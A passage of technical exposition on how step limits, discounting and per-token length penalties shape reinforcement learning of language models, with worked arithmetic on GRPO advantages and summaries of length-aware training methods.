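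A step limit gives 0 to any attempt that takes too long. With a limit of 45 moves and no failed moves, a 20-move route and a 40-move route both score 1, so the limit creates no preference between them. If one move in ten fails and leaves the agent where it was, the 40-move route finishes in time only about 71% of the time, while the 20-move route almost always does. The limit then favours shorter routes because they leave more room for failed moves.

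Reinforcement learning for language models usually limits response length but doesn't discount later rewards. Liu and colleagues define the return of a response as the sum of its token rewards, so a right answer is worth 1 whether it takes 50 tokens or 5,000. A discount of 0.99 per token, which would be mild in a maze, would reduce the value of a right 1,000-token answer to about 0.00004. The length limit is equivalent to a step limit, and it favours brevity only when the model risks reaching it.

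### What a charge for length costs

Developers can subtract a small amount from the reward for every token, but a uniform penalty does the most harm on difficult problems. Suppose the penalty is 0.0001 per token, so that 1,000 extra tokens must raise the pass rate by more than 10 percentage points to increase the net reward. On an easy problem, cutting the reasoning from 2,000 tokens to 200 might lower the pass rate from 99% to 98%, but it would raise the net reward from 0.79 to 0.96. On a hard problem, 2,000 tokens might give a pass rate of 15%, for a net reward of -0.05, while a ten-token guess with a 1% chance of being right would get +0.009. The penalty therefore trains the model to guess on the problems where reasoning helps most.

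GRPO can give even a tiny length penalty a large effect. If all four answers in a group are right and have 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens, their rewards after the penalty are 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96. Dividing their differences from the mean by the standard deviation gives advantages from +1.34 to -1.34, about as large as those that separate right answers from wrong ones. Without the division, the advantages would range from +0.015 to -0.015.

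Zhu, Chen and Mao (2025), in *Think in Blocks*, penalise long reasoning more as the model's accuracy rises. The model outputs the number of reasoning blocks it will use, and the reward includes penalties for that number and for the blocks' average length. The penalties are zero while accuracy is below a lower bound and reach full strength at an upper bound, so the model learns to answer correctly before it learns to shorten its reasoning. Users can also cap the number of blocks, with a minor loss of accuracy according to the paper.

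A reward for brevity doesn't always lower accuracy. With a reward that took length into account, the training method in *RPO* (2026) produced higher accuracy than GRPO and the related algorithm DAPO on models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, averaged over three runs. Without that reward, accuracy under the method could fall. All the runs had a limit of 4,096 tokens, so brevity may have helped partly by letting more answers finish within the limit.
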